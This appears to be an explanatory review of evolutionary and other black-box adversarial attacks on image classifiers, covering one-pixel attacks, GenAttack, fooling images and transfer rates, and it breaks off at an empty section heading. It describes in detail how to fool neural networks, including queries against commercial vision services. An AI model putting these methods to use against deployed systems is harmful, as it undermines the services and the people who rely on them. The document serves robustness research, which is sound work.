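# Bio-inspired adversarial attacks on deep neural networks and their transferability

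## Adversarial examples and search methods borrowed from biology

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would still read it correctly. The usual illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, but labelled it a gibbon after the researchers shifted its pixel values too little for a person to see.

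A neural network is a differentiable function, so anyone who has its weights can compute how the output responds to each pixel and change every pixel in the direction that makes an error more likely. Most adversarial examples come from following the gradient like this. A smaller body of work uses search methods borrowed from biology instead. Some of these methods mutate and breed a population of candidate images, while others move a swarm of candidates towards the best one found so far. They need only the model's outputs, which are usually all an outsider can get. How they compare with gradient attacks, and whether their images also fool networks they were never tried on, matters for judging whether a model is robust or only hard to attack with one kind of method.

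The vulnerability is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two groups who fooled linear spam filters in 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, demonstrated it in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their adversarial perturbations reduced accuracy to 0% with a standard deviation of about 0.06, where 1 is the full range from black to white. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though a person could hardly read the digits. The damage comes from the direction of the change, so an attack has to search for that direction.

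### Measuring the change

A classifier takes an image x, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, returns a score f_k(x) for every class k, and predicts the class with the highest score. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition of an adversarial example that most of the field uses. Given an image x of true class y, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example if its highest-scoring class is not y, it is still a valid image, and its distance from x is at most ε. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured.

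Take a grey image of four pixels with the values 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80, and suppose an attacker turns it into 0.20, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.76. Two pixels have moved, one by +0.03 and the other by −0.04. Researchers use three measures, or norms:

- L0 counts the altered values. Here it is 2.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of the change: √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- L-infinity is the largest single alteration, 0.04.

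The same image is therefore within an L2 budget of 0.05 and outside an L-infinity budget of 0.03. The norms differ much more on real images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and changing each by 0.03 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.03 but an L2 distance of about 11.6. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L0 distance of 1 but also an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible, which is why the one-pixel attack is an L0 attack. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, so an L0 distance of 1 by their definition can mean three changed values.

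All three norms are proxies for the actual requirement, that a person would still read the image correctly. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

Attacks can be untargeted, succeeding with any wrong answer, or targeted, which is harder because they must produce a specific wrong answer the attacker chose beforehand. The distinction matters most on ImageNet, the large photograph collection behind many results in this field, because several of its 1,000 classes look alike. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that an untargeted attack there may only change the label from Siberian husky to Alaskan malamute. A high untargeted success rate can therefore include many harmless errors of this kind.

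### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. Few outsiders have this access, but NIST defends the assumption as a way to test against the worst case. All other attacks are black-box to some degree. The attacker sends the model an input and gets an answer back. Each exchange is one query, and attacks are usually measured by how many queries they need.

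An attack is score-based if the model's answer includes the class probabilities or the raw scores behind them (the logits), and decision-based if the answer is only the predicted label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that the field had neglected decision-based attacks even though deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. Their Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, starts from random noise that the model already puts in a different class from the original photograph. It then takes small random steps towards the photograph and keeps only the steps after which the label is still wrong.

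An attacker can also avoid querying the target model by building the adversarial example on a source model they control, then trying it on the target in the hope that it works there too. Papers use the term "transfer attack" inconsistently, and not all such attacks are query-free. NIST describes methods that train the source model on the target's outputs, which requires queries, as well as methods that never query the target before the attack.

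### Following the gradient

Training gives every network a loss function L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network with weights θ does badly on the image x of true class y. Training lowers the loss by changing θ. A gradient attack holds θ fixed and raises the loss by changing x. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

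The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, and the formula uses only the sign of each entry. Suppose the gradient for the four-pixel image above is (0.3, −1.2, 0.1, 2.0) and ε is 0.04. The second pixel then decreases by 0.04 and the others increase by 0.04, which gives 0.24, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.84. Pixels with a weak gradient change as much as pixels with a strong one because the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so changing all of them by ε stays within the limit.

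Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such tiny steps are enough. If a single unit multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds the results, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the sum shifts by 0.007 for an input of 100 values and by about 10.5 for a colour photograph of 150,528 values. Deep networks are not linear, but many behave linearly enough for the same argument to apply. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one FGSM step made a maxout network, a type popular at the time, misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

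One step assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way out to the edge of the budget, and it doesn't. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps of size α instead, and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Π is projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, this is clipping. With ε = 0.04 and α = 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.50 goes to 0.53 on the first step. The second step would take it to 0.56, so the attack sets it back to 0.54. FGSM is the special case of a single step of length ε.

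Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack for testing robustness. For each of five test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they started the attack from 100,000 random points within the budget. The runs ended at different images but at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on the gradient alone will do much better than PGD, and they trained networks on PGD's adversarial examples. These networks reached a robust accuracy (the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within a stated budget) of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that there may be isolated points of much higher loss that gradient steps do not reach. Some defences also cause gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an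 attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In both cases, a search that does not use gradients might find adversarial examples that PGD misses.

### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary attack improves a population of candidate changes by variation and selection. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey of the area, give the general procedure, and nearly every evolutionary attack is a version of it:

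1. Create a population of candidates, usually at random. For the four-pixel image a candidate could be a list of four changes, such as (+0.04, −0.04, 0, +0.04).
2. Compute the fitness of each, the number by which the attack ranks them. This normally costs one query per candidate.
3. Select parents, with a preference for fit candidates.
4. Vary them. Mutation alters a candidate at random. Recombination, or crossover, joins parts of two parents, for instance the first two changes from one and the last two from the other.
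5. Replace the old population with the fittest of the parents and offspring together, and return to step 3 until a candidate fools the model or the queries run out.

Evolutionary attacks don't need gradients. The fitness function can be any score that ranks candidates, and the search can cover variables that have no gradient, such as the position of a pixel or the choice of a word. However, these attacks need many queries. A population of 50 that runs for 100 generations sends about 5,000 images to the model, while a 40-step PGD attack computes 40 gradients. Swarm attacks also need many queries. They move candidates through the search space, guided by the best positions found so far, instead of breeding them.

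For score-based attacks a common fitness function is the margin, the score of the true class minus the largest other score:

margin(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), taken over all classes k other than y

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat the scores 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for fox and 0.10 for dog. The margin is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Candidate A changes the scores to 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, and candidate B changes them to 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10. A lowers the cat score more, but B ranks higher because its fox score is closer to its cat score, which gives it a margin of 0.06 compared with A's 0.17. Once the margin falls below zero, the label changes and the untargeted attack has succeeded. Lower values are better here, while papers that maximise fitness reverse the sign.

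An attacker who sees only the model's labels cannot compute a margin. The decision-based attacks in the survey by Dong and colleagues therefore work with candidates that already fool the model and rank them by how small a change they require.

Gradient-free attacks that borrow nothing from biology are serious competitors to those that do. The Square Attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, uses no population or crossover. It keeps one candidate, recolours a randomly placed square, and accepts the result if the margin drops. Any claim that evolution itself helps needs to be tested against a method this simple.

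### Two meanings of "bio-inspired"

Besides attacks that use search methods borrowed from biology, "bio-inspired" also describes attacks in which the object shown to the camera imitates an animal, for example in its camouflage or movement. These attacks have an obvious precedent in nature. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) reproduces a picture of a mimic octopus, an animal that takes on the patterning of a banded sea snake, and ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labels it a sea snake. The paper also presents the eyespots of peacocks and butterflies as natural adversarial patterns.

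The two meanings of "bio-inspired" are independent. A genetic algorithm can produce noise that resembles nothing alive, and an engineer can optimise a camouflage pattern with ordinary gradients. Both kinds of work are part of the subject, but success in one is not evidence for the other. Separate research on defences also uses the term. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017), for example, describes a training scheme modelled on the dendrites of nerve cells.

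### Transfer between networks

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples fooling the source model that also fool the target model. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, write it as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the source and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. If an attacker alters 200 images, 160 of them fool the source, and 40 of those 160 also fool the target, the transfer rate is 25%. For targeted attacks, *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) adds a stricter count, which includes only examples that the target model assigns to the class the attacker chose.

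Some papers divide by all the images, which would make the same result 20%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that this figure mixes transfer with the attack's strength on its source model and both models' ordinary accuracy. It therefore counts only images that both models classified correctly beforehand and that then fooled the source. The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Suppose one attack fools its source on half the images and 40% of those transfer, while another fools its source every time and 25% transfer. The second attack ranks higher over all images, 25% to 20%, even though the first one's successful examples transfer more often. Evolutionary and gradient attacks often have different success rates on the source, so this problem arises when comparing them. The conditional figure can also mislead, since an attack that succeeds only on the easiest images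 may owe its high rate to those images.

The same December 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues contains the first report of transfer between deep networks. They split the MNIST training images into two non-overlapping halves and trained small networks on each. Adversarial examples that fooled one network every time caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network trained on the other half, compared with 2.3% or less on unaltered digits. Transfer depended heavily on the size of the perturbations. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced 2.7%.

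They may not have been the first to exploit it. Brendel and colleagues note that Biggio and co-workers, also in 2013, had already attacked a black-box model using a substitute trained on its labels.

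## Differential evolution and attacks that change a few pixels

The best-known evolutionary attack changes a single pixel. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched for that pixel with differential evolution, which follows the loop described above but creates and selects offspring differently.

### How differential evolution works

Many evolutionary algorithms mutate a candidate by adding random noise, and someone has to decide how strong the noise should be. Differential evolution takes the size of its steps from the population itself. To make a child, it picks three members at random, a, b and c, and adds a fraction F of the difference between two of them to the third:

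child = a + F · (b − c)

Suppose the candidates are pixel positions, F is 0.5, and the three members are (10, 12), (20, 8) and (14, 16). The child is then (10, 12) + 0.5 × [(20, 8) − (14, 16)] = (10, 12) + (3, −4) = (13, 8). Early in the search the candidates are far apart, so the differences are large and the children are spread across the image. As the candidates cluster around a promising position, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer, even though F stays the same.

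Each child competes only with the parent at the same position in the list, and the better of the two survives. A mediocre candidate in a remote part of the image can therefore stay until its own child beats it, however good the rest of the population is. This keeps the population varied, which is useful when most of the image contains no information about where the vulnerable pixels are. Many versions also use crossover, in which a child takes some of its values from the formula and copies the rest from its parent.

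### The one-pixel attack

A candidate in the one-pixel attack is a list of five numbers: the two coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. Su and colleagues started with 400 random candidates and created 400 children per generation for up to 100 generations, with F = 0.5 and no crossover. A full run therefore takes about 40,000 queries. The attack is score-based because its fitness is a class probability. On CIFAR-10 this was usually the probability of a wrong class chosen beforehand, which the search maximized, while on ImageNet it was the probability of the true class, which the search minimized.

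Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign, as a + F · (b + c), which is almost certainly a misprint. With a plus sign, the three members above would produce (27, 24), and the children's coordinates would average twice the population's, putting the average child outside a 32-pixel-wide image. *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2023) gives the standard formula, with a minus sign.

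The one-pixel attack is an L0 attack, so it doesn't limit how much the pixel can change. In successful attacks, the pixel's colour values changed by an average of 123 to 158 on a scale from 0 to 255, depending on the network.

### Success on two versions of CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks on two versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, the original and one from a Kaggle competition. The table shows the share of images on which the untargeted attack succeeded, along with results for a random search that they ran only on the Kaggle images.

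| Network | Kaggle set, differential evolution | Kaggle set, random search | Original set, differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% | 22.60% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 41.72% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 31.40% |

The average success rate is about 30% on the original test set and 68.36% on the Kaggle set. The abstract gives only the Kaggle figure, which is the one later papers usually cite. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites a success rate of up to 68% on CIFAR-10.

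Part of the gap comes from differences between the two image sets. Su and colleagues noticed duplicates, rotations, clipping, blur and random bad pixels among the 300,000 images in the Kaggle set. The networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner original images, which makes predictions on those images harder to change.

The rules for counting a success also differ. On the original set, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. On the Kaggle set, they attacked all images and treated the network's own prediction as the true label. The networks were wrong on 12% to 15% of those images before any attack. Changing a wrong label, which might even correct it, does not produce an adversarial example in the usual sense.

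The number of attempts seems to matter less. Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks on each Kaggle image, one for each wrong class, and counted a success if any of them worked. On the original set they tried both this method and a single untargeted attack, and the results were close (22.67% and 22.60% for AllConv), although the targeted runs had a smaller population and fewer generations. The figures for the original set are better for comparison with other attacks.

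One pixel matters less in a larger image. Su and colleagues fooled AlexNet, a network from 2012, on 16.04% of 150 ImageNet photographs by changing one pixel. They resized the photographs to 227 by 227, or 51,529 pixels, so the search could not have tried every pixel. Bartlett and colleagues add that the attack succeeded mainly on images that the network had originally classified with low confidence.

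Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) replicated the ImageNet result in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*. They reran the attack on 1,000 images and fooled AlexNet on 15.4% of them. The rates were lower for two later networks, 11.1% for VGG-16 and 7.1% for Inception-v3, but they allowed only 10,000 queries for these networks, compared with 40,000 for AlexNet.

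### Whether evolution helps

The random search in the table recolours random pixels without using the results of earlier attempts. Differential evolution beat it on all three networks, but it is unclear how fair the comparison was. Su and colleagues first say that the random search made 100 attempts per image, and then that both methods used 80,000 evaluations. The second figure also conflicts with their settings for differential evolution, which allow 40,000 evaluations per run.

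If random search made only 100 attempts, it would have fooled AllConv on half the images after trying at most a tenth of the pixels, and differential evolution might have done better simply because it had hundreds of times more queries. If random search made 80,000 attempts, differential evolution's lead would show that it finds pixels that a long random search misses.

On small images, a nearly exhaustive search is also feasible. Roith and colleagues point out that if each colour channel can only be fully on or fully off, a pixel has eight possible colours, so the search takes eight queries per pixel. A CIFAR-10 image would take 8,192 queries. The attack by Su and colleagues needed between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations on average, depending on the network. It can choose intermediate colours that the exhaustive search would miss, but it has little room to save queries on images this small.

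ImageNet is a better test, since the same exhaustive search would take 401,408 queries on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Roith and colleagues compared several optimisers on ImageNet with an equal budget. On AlexNet, differential evolution succeeded on 15.4% of images. A method that keeps one candidate and makes random jumps from it, some of them long, succeeded on 5.9%. Natural evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from random samples, succeeded on 1.7%. Roith and colleagues note that the loss has little structure in this problem, which gives such an estimate little information to use.

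When it succeeded, the single-candidate method needed far fewer queries than differential evolution, with a median of 18 against 785 on AlexNet. However, it solved only the easy images, so its low query count is weak evidence of its efficiency on the others.

These results are good evidence that differential evolution beats simpler searches at finding a single pixel to change, but consensus-based optimisation does too. In that method, the candidates drift towards an average of the population weighted by fitness. It reached 15.0% on AlexNet and was about level with differential evolution on the other two networks. Both methods begin with many candidates across the image, which may matter more than the formula for generating new ones.

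Clare, Marques and Correia (2024), in *Evolutionary Adversarial One-Pixel Attacks*, compared three evolutionary algorithms on CIFAR-10: differential evolution, a genetic algorithm, and CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a normal distribution whose centre and shape it keeps adjusting. Their code also includes a random attack as a baseline. Besides success rates and query counts, they measured how many different adversarial examples each algorithm found per image, how much of the search space it covered, and how strongly it distorted the image. These measures can separate algorithms with similar success rates, for example when one keeps finding the same weak spot and another finds many.

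In their review of 32 studies, Morshed and colleagues describe genetic algorithms as less efficient than differential evolution, and CMA-ES as fast on small datasets but poor at finding varied solutions. They warn against treating this as a ranking, because the studies used different datasets, networks and budgets. Differential evolution is the most common choice in these studies, but they do not take this as evidence that it is better.

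### Why one pixel can be enough

The success of one-pixel attacks is hard to reconcile with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that tiny changes to many inputs add up. For a linear unit with an average weight of 0.01, as in the earlier example, changing the three colour values of one pixel by 0.5 each shifts the sum by only 0.015. Su and colleagues suggest that such accumulation may not be necessary to explain why networks are so sensitive.

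Vargas and Su (2020), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, tested how much the position of the pixel matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and succeeded on 59% against LeNet, a small early network, and on 33% against a much deeper ResNet. They then repeated each successful attack with the same colour change on a different pixel. The attack still worked 4.9% of the time on LeNet and 3.1% on ResNet when the new pixel was chosen at random, compared with 33.1% and 31.3% when it was one of the original pixel's eight neighbours.

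They conclude that the weak points are receptive fields, the patches of the image that individual units respond to, rather than single pixels. A convolutional layer slides a small window over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. With a 3 by 3 pixel window, every pixel away from the border falls inside nine windows, six of which also contain the pixel next to it. Changing either pixel therefore affects many of the same units.

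The locality result and the close agreement between two very different networks both support this account. But the attack failed at about two thirds of the neighbouring pixels. The window gives each position its own weight, so the same colour change has a different effect one pixel away.

Vargas and Su also traced how the change spreads through the network. At each layer, they subtracted the activations for the original image from those for the altered one and mapped the difference. In one successful attack on ResNet, the effect of a single pixel grew until it strongly influenced more than a quarter of the last layer's map. The effect spread just as strongly in some failed attacks, including one that lowered the network's confidence only from 100% to 99%. On average, the maps for successful and failed attacks looked very similar, so they show that one pixel can affect the whole network but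 don't explain why only some attacks change the label.

### From one pixel to a few dozen

The success rate rises quickly when the attack may change more pixels. With three pixels, Su and colleagues raised their success rate against AllConv from 68.71% to 86.53% on the Kaggle images.

Bartlett and colleagues use differential evolution to determine how many pixels to change. Each candidate is a list of pixel changes of any length, and each variation step adds entries, deletes one, or applies the differential formula to the colours. They tested the attack on 50 ImageNet photographs that VGG19 had classified correctly with 80% to 90% confidence. Against VGG16, the attack succeeded in every run and changed 67 of the 50,176 pixels on average. It took about 32 generations of 20 candidates, or about 640 queries.

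A second version also tried to minimise the number of altered pixels. It needed only 54, but took 90 generations and failed in some runs on a fifth of the images. *Attacking convolutional neural network using differential evolution* instead builds a limit on visible distortion into the fitness function, so the attack may alter more pixels but changes each less.

Bartlett and colleagues compared their method only with BMI-FGSM, which uses differential evolution to guess gradient signs, and they ran BMI-FGSM with a much smaller population than its developers had used. Random search would have been a harder test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) developed Sparse-RS, a random search for attacks that change few pixels. They report that its untargeted version outperformed all black-box L0 attacks, and even the white-box ones, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

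*Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (2023) describes an attack that keeps a population of candidates and samples new ones in a way that imitates crossover and mutation. With a small query budget on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it had a higher success rate than the random search Sparse-RS and changed fewer pixels. Evolution can therefore beat a strong random search on this problem, but whether it does, and by how much, depends on the design of the attack.

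These attacks all need the model's scores, whereas SparseEvo needs only its labels. *RLGPA* (2026), which introduces a newer label-only attack, describes SparseEvo as evolving masks. A mask records which pixels may differ from the original.

A search over masks can work without scores. Suppose an altered image of four pixels fools the model, and its mask is 1, 1, 1, 0, so the first three pixels differ from the original. Variation produces the child mask 1, 0, 1, 0, which restores the second pixel. If the label is still wrong, the child is better than its parent because it changes one pixel fewer, but if the label returns to the correct class, the search discards the child. According to *RLGPA*, SparseEvo performs strongly against both convolutional networks and transformers, the architecture behind most recent vision and language models.

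### A greedy rival

*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the population with a greedy search, one pixel at a time. It ranks the pixels by the gradient of a source model that the attacker controls, then visits them in that order. At each pixel it tries all eight ways of moving the red, green and blue values up or down by ε, and keeps the best one if it lowers the target model's margin. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, the same number as the exhaustive one-pixel search, but *GreedyPixel* accumulates changes from pixel to pixel.

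GreedyPixel benefits from the source model's pixel ranking but does not require it. With ε = 4/255, the attack fooled a WideResNet on all 1,000 CIFAR-10 images tested, using an average of 1,997 queries with the ranking and 2,220 with the pixels in random order. The ranking mattered somewhat more on ImageNet, where the attack fooled a ResNet-50 within 20,000 queries on 60.0% of images with the ranking and 54.9% without it.

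GreedyPixel also needs to change only a few pixels when ε is not limited. In that setting, it fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of ImageNet images with 980 queries on average, which is about 120 pixels at eight queries per pixel. Wang and colleagues compared it with BruSLe, a sparse attack that uses Bayesian search and that they limited to 50 pixels. BruSLe changed fewer pixels with about as many queries (913), but it succeeded on slightly fewer images (98.0%).

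Neither method is evolutionary, and Wang and colleagues did not compare them with an evolutionary attack. They chose BruSLe because earlier work had shown it to be more successful than the one-pixel attack. GreedyPixel is therefore strong indirect evidence against using differential evolution when the attacker may change dozens of pixels. It is not evidence about the single-pixel case, where there are no successive changes to accumulate.

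People can usually see these changes, even though the attacks alter few pixels. Wang and colleagues asked 30 participants which altered images they could not tell from the originals. None of the 50 CIFAR-10 images altered by BruSLe passed this test, and only 2 of the 50 ImageNet images did. For GreedyPixel without a limit on ε, 4 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images passed. The altered images are still adversarial examples, because people can recognise what they show.

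### Results on newer networks

Most of the evidence on one-pixel attacks comes from old convolutional networks. Morshed and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2026 and found almost no standardised tests on vision transformers or on the image encoders of multimodal models such as CLIP, which links images to text. They stress that this gap is not evidence that newer networks are either more or less vulnerable. Su and colleagues' success rates therefore cannot be applied to 2026 models.

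More evidence exists for attacks that change a few dozen pixels or more. Against ViT-Base, a vision transformer, BruSLe succeeded on 98.6% of ImageNet images with 50 pixels and an average of 1,509 queries. GreedyPixel succeeded on all of them with 1,620 queries, which corresponds to about 200 changed pixels. Both needed around 65% more queries than on ResNet-50, so the transformer was only a little harder to fool. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) extends black-box pixel attacks to four multimodal models and changes less than 0.04% of the image, or about 20 pixels in a 224 by 224 image.

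Adversarial training, the defence that Mądry and colleagues built on PGD, protects much less against attacks that change a few pixels than against small changes across the image. Wang and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, one of them at the top of a public robustness ranking. AutoAttack, a standard combination of white-box and black-box attacks, succeeded 14% to 22% of the time with ε = 4/255. BruSLe succeeded 57% to 76% of the time with ten pixels and no limit on ε, which is a reason to test defences in both L0 and L-infinity. GreedyPixel reached 83% to 93%, but it used its full budget of 20,000 queries, enough to visit every pixel twice, so its result doesn't measure the effect of changing only a few pixels.

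Wang and colleagues also tried GreedyPixel on two commercial services, Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition. With 400 queries and at most 50 altered pixels per image, they lowered the services' confidence in the correct label, in some cases to zero. They present these as individual examples and give no success rate.

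## Genetic algorithms that breed whole images

The one-pixel attack searches over five numbers, whereas a genetic algorithm can treat every pixel value as a gene and breed whole images. A 256 by 256 colour image then has 196,608 genes, far too many to test one at a time with a few thousand queries. The image encoding and the starting point of the search therefore matter a great deal.

### Fooling images

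Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images from scratch instead of altering photographs. They had hoped for recognisable pictures but got "fooling images", which networks labelled with high confidence although people could not recognise anything in them. These are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because people have no correct label for them. But the study showed early on that evolution could exploit a network using only its outputs.

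The MAP-Elites algorithm keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks one of these images at random, mutates it and runs the result through the network. The new image then replaces the stored image for every class in which it scores higher. A mutated copy of the best lizard image can therefore become the best snake image, and a single run covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

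Nguyen and colleagues encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel has its own numbers, which start as random noise and mutate independently. In the indirect encoding, the genome is a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates, using a combination of simple functions such as sines and Gaussians. A sine of the vertical coordinate repeats a pattern from top to bottom, and a Gaussian of the horizontal coordinate makes the left half mirror the right. One mutation can therefore change the whole picture in an orderly way.

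Both encodings fooled LeNet on MNIST. Within 50 generations, the direct encoding produced noise images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. Against AlexNet, the direct encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 classes. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, which suggests that the choice of encoding mattered far more than the length of the search.

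The indirectly encoded images often contain some feature of the class. The "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Many images repeat such a feature, and when Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They suggest that a classifier only has to learn what separates one class from the others, so an image with enough of these distinguishing features can get a high score even if it looks nothing like the training photographs.

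Nguyen and colleagues also fooled the network without evolution. Starting from a nearly blank image, they followed the gradient of a class's score and again reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable results. These images looked different from the evolved ones.

They also tried to fix the problem by retraining the networks with an added class for fooling images. This failed on MNIST, where they repeated the cycle of retraining and evolving new images up to 15 times and the new images still reached 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained ImageNet network had partly learned to recognise the encoding. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on a public website with the same kind of encoding in the fooling class.

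### Fooling a second network

Nguyen and colleagues then tested the evolved images on networks that had not been used to evolve them. Two networks with the same architecture and training data, but different random starting weights, gave the same top label to 64.4% of the ImageNet images and 46.0% of the MNIST images. Both gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the MNIST images.

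A change of architecture reduced the agreement further. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Both rates are far above the roughly 0.1% expected if the networks chose at random among 1,000 classes. These figures are closest to a targeted transfer rate, because the second network had to choose the same class as the first. But they count all evolved images, including those that the first network labelled with little confidence, so they may understate how well the most successful images transfer.

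A genetic algorithm can also target several networks at once. Nguyen and colleagues used the average score of three different networks as the fitness. After 4,000 generations, the evolved images reached at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence was 65.2%.

### GenAttack, step by step

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, applied a genetic algorithm to real images and kept the changes small. Their attack is score-based and targeted, and it works within an L-infinity budget ε. It runs as follows:

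1. Make six copies of the original image and add a random amount between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the fitness of each candidate from the network's probabilities.
3. If the fittest candidate gets the target label, stop. Otherwise copy it unchanged into the next generation, a rule known as elitism.
4. Fill the other five places with children. For each child, draw two parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates.
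5. Take each of the child's pixel values from one parent or the other (crossover).
6. Mutate the child by adding random noise to some of its values. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, each value has a 5% chance of mutating.
7. Clip every value that has moved more than ε from the original, and return to step 2.

The fitness is the log-odds of the target class t:

fitness(x) = log f_t(x) − log Σ f_k(x), summed over all classes k other than t

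A target probability of 0.12 gives a fitness of about −2, 0.27 gives about −1, and 0.50 gives 0. The attack converts these values into selection probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each fitness by a temperature τ, raises e to that power, and scales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, three candidates with fitness −2, −1 and 0 give powers of e equal to 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and selection probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

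A lower temperature favours the best candidate more strongly. The released code, UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory's *GenAttack* (2018), uses a default of 0.3, which would raise the best candidate's probability in this example from 0.67 to 0.96. Its commands for MNIST and CIFAR-10 use 0.1, which would raise the probability above 0.999. Both parents are then almost always the same candidate, so crossover rarely changes anything. Unless the candidates' fitness values are close together, GenAttack at these settings mostly makes several mutated copies of its best image each generation.

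The crossover formula that Alzantot and colleagues print contains an error. It takes each pixel value from the first parent with probability

p = fitness(parent 1) / (fitness(parent 1) + fitness(parent 2))

This formula only makes sense for positive fitness values. If the first parent has a fitness of −1 and the second −2, then p = −1/−3 = 0.33, so the child takes two thirds of its values from the worse parent. This would happen throughout the search. As long as the target class is not the network's top prediction, its probability cannot exceed 0.5, so the fitness cannot be positive.

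The released code doesn't have this problem, because it uses the parents' selection probabilities instead of their fitness. In the same example, the better parent contributes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.09), or 73%, of the values. Anyone who reimplements GenAttack from the printed formula will therefore get a worse attack. Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.genetic_attack* (2019), a separate implementation, also uses selection probabilities.

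For ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues made two further changes. They evolved a 96 by 96 pixel noise pattern and enlarged it smoothly to the network's input size of 299 by 299, which cuts the number of genes from 268,203 to 27,648. They also made mutations rarer and smaller whenever the search stalled. Together, these changes reduced the median number of queries against Inception-v3 from 97,493 to 11,081. In the example that Alzantot supplies with the code, where the attack makes a network label a squirrel as a parking meter, the number falls from 74,171 to 11,696. Neither comparison shows how much of the reduction came from the smaller search space and how much from the adaptive mutation.

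In Alzantot and colleagues' tests, larger populations succeeded in fewer generations but used more queries in each, so a population of six was a reasonable compromise.

### How much GenAttack saves

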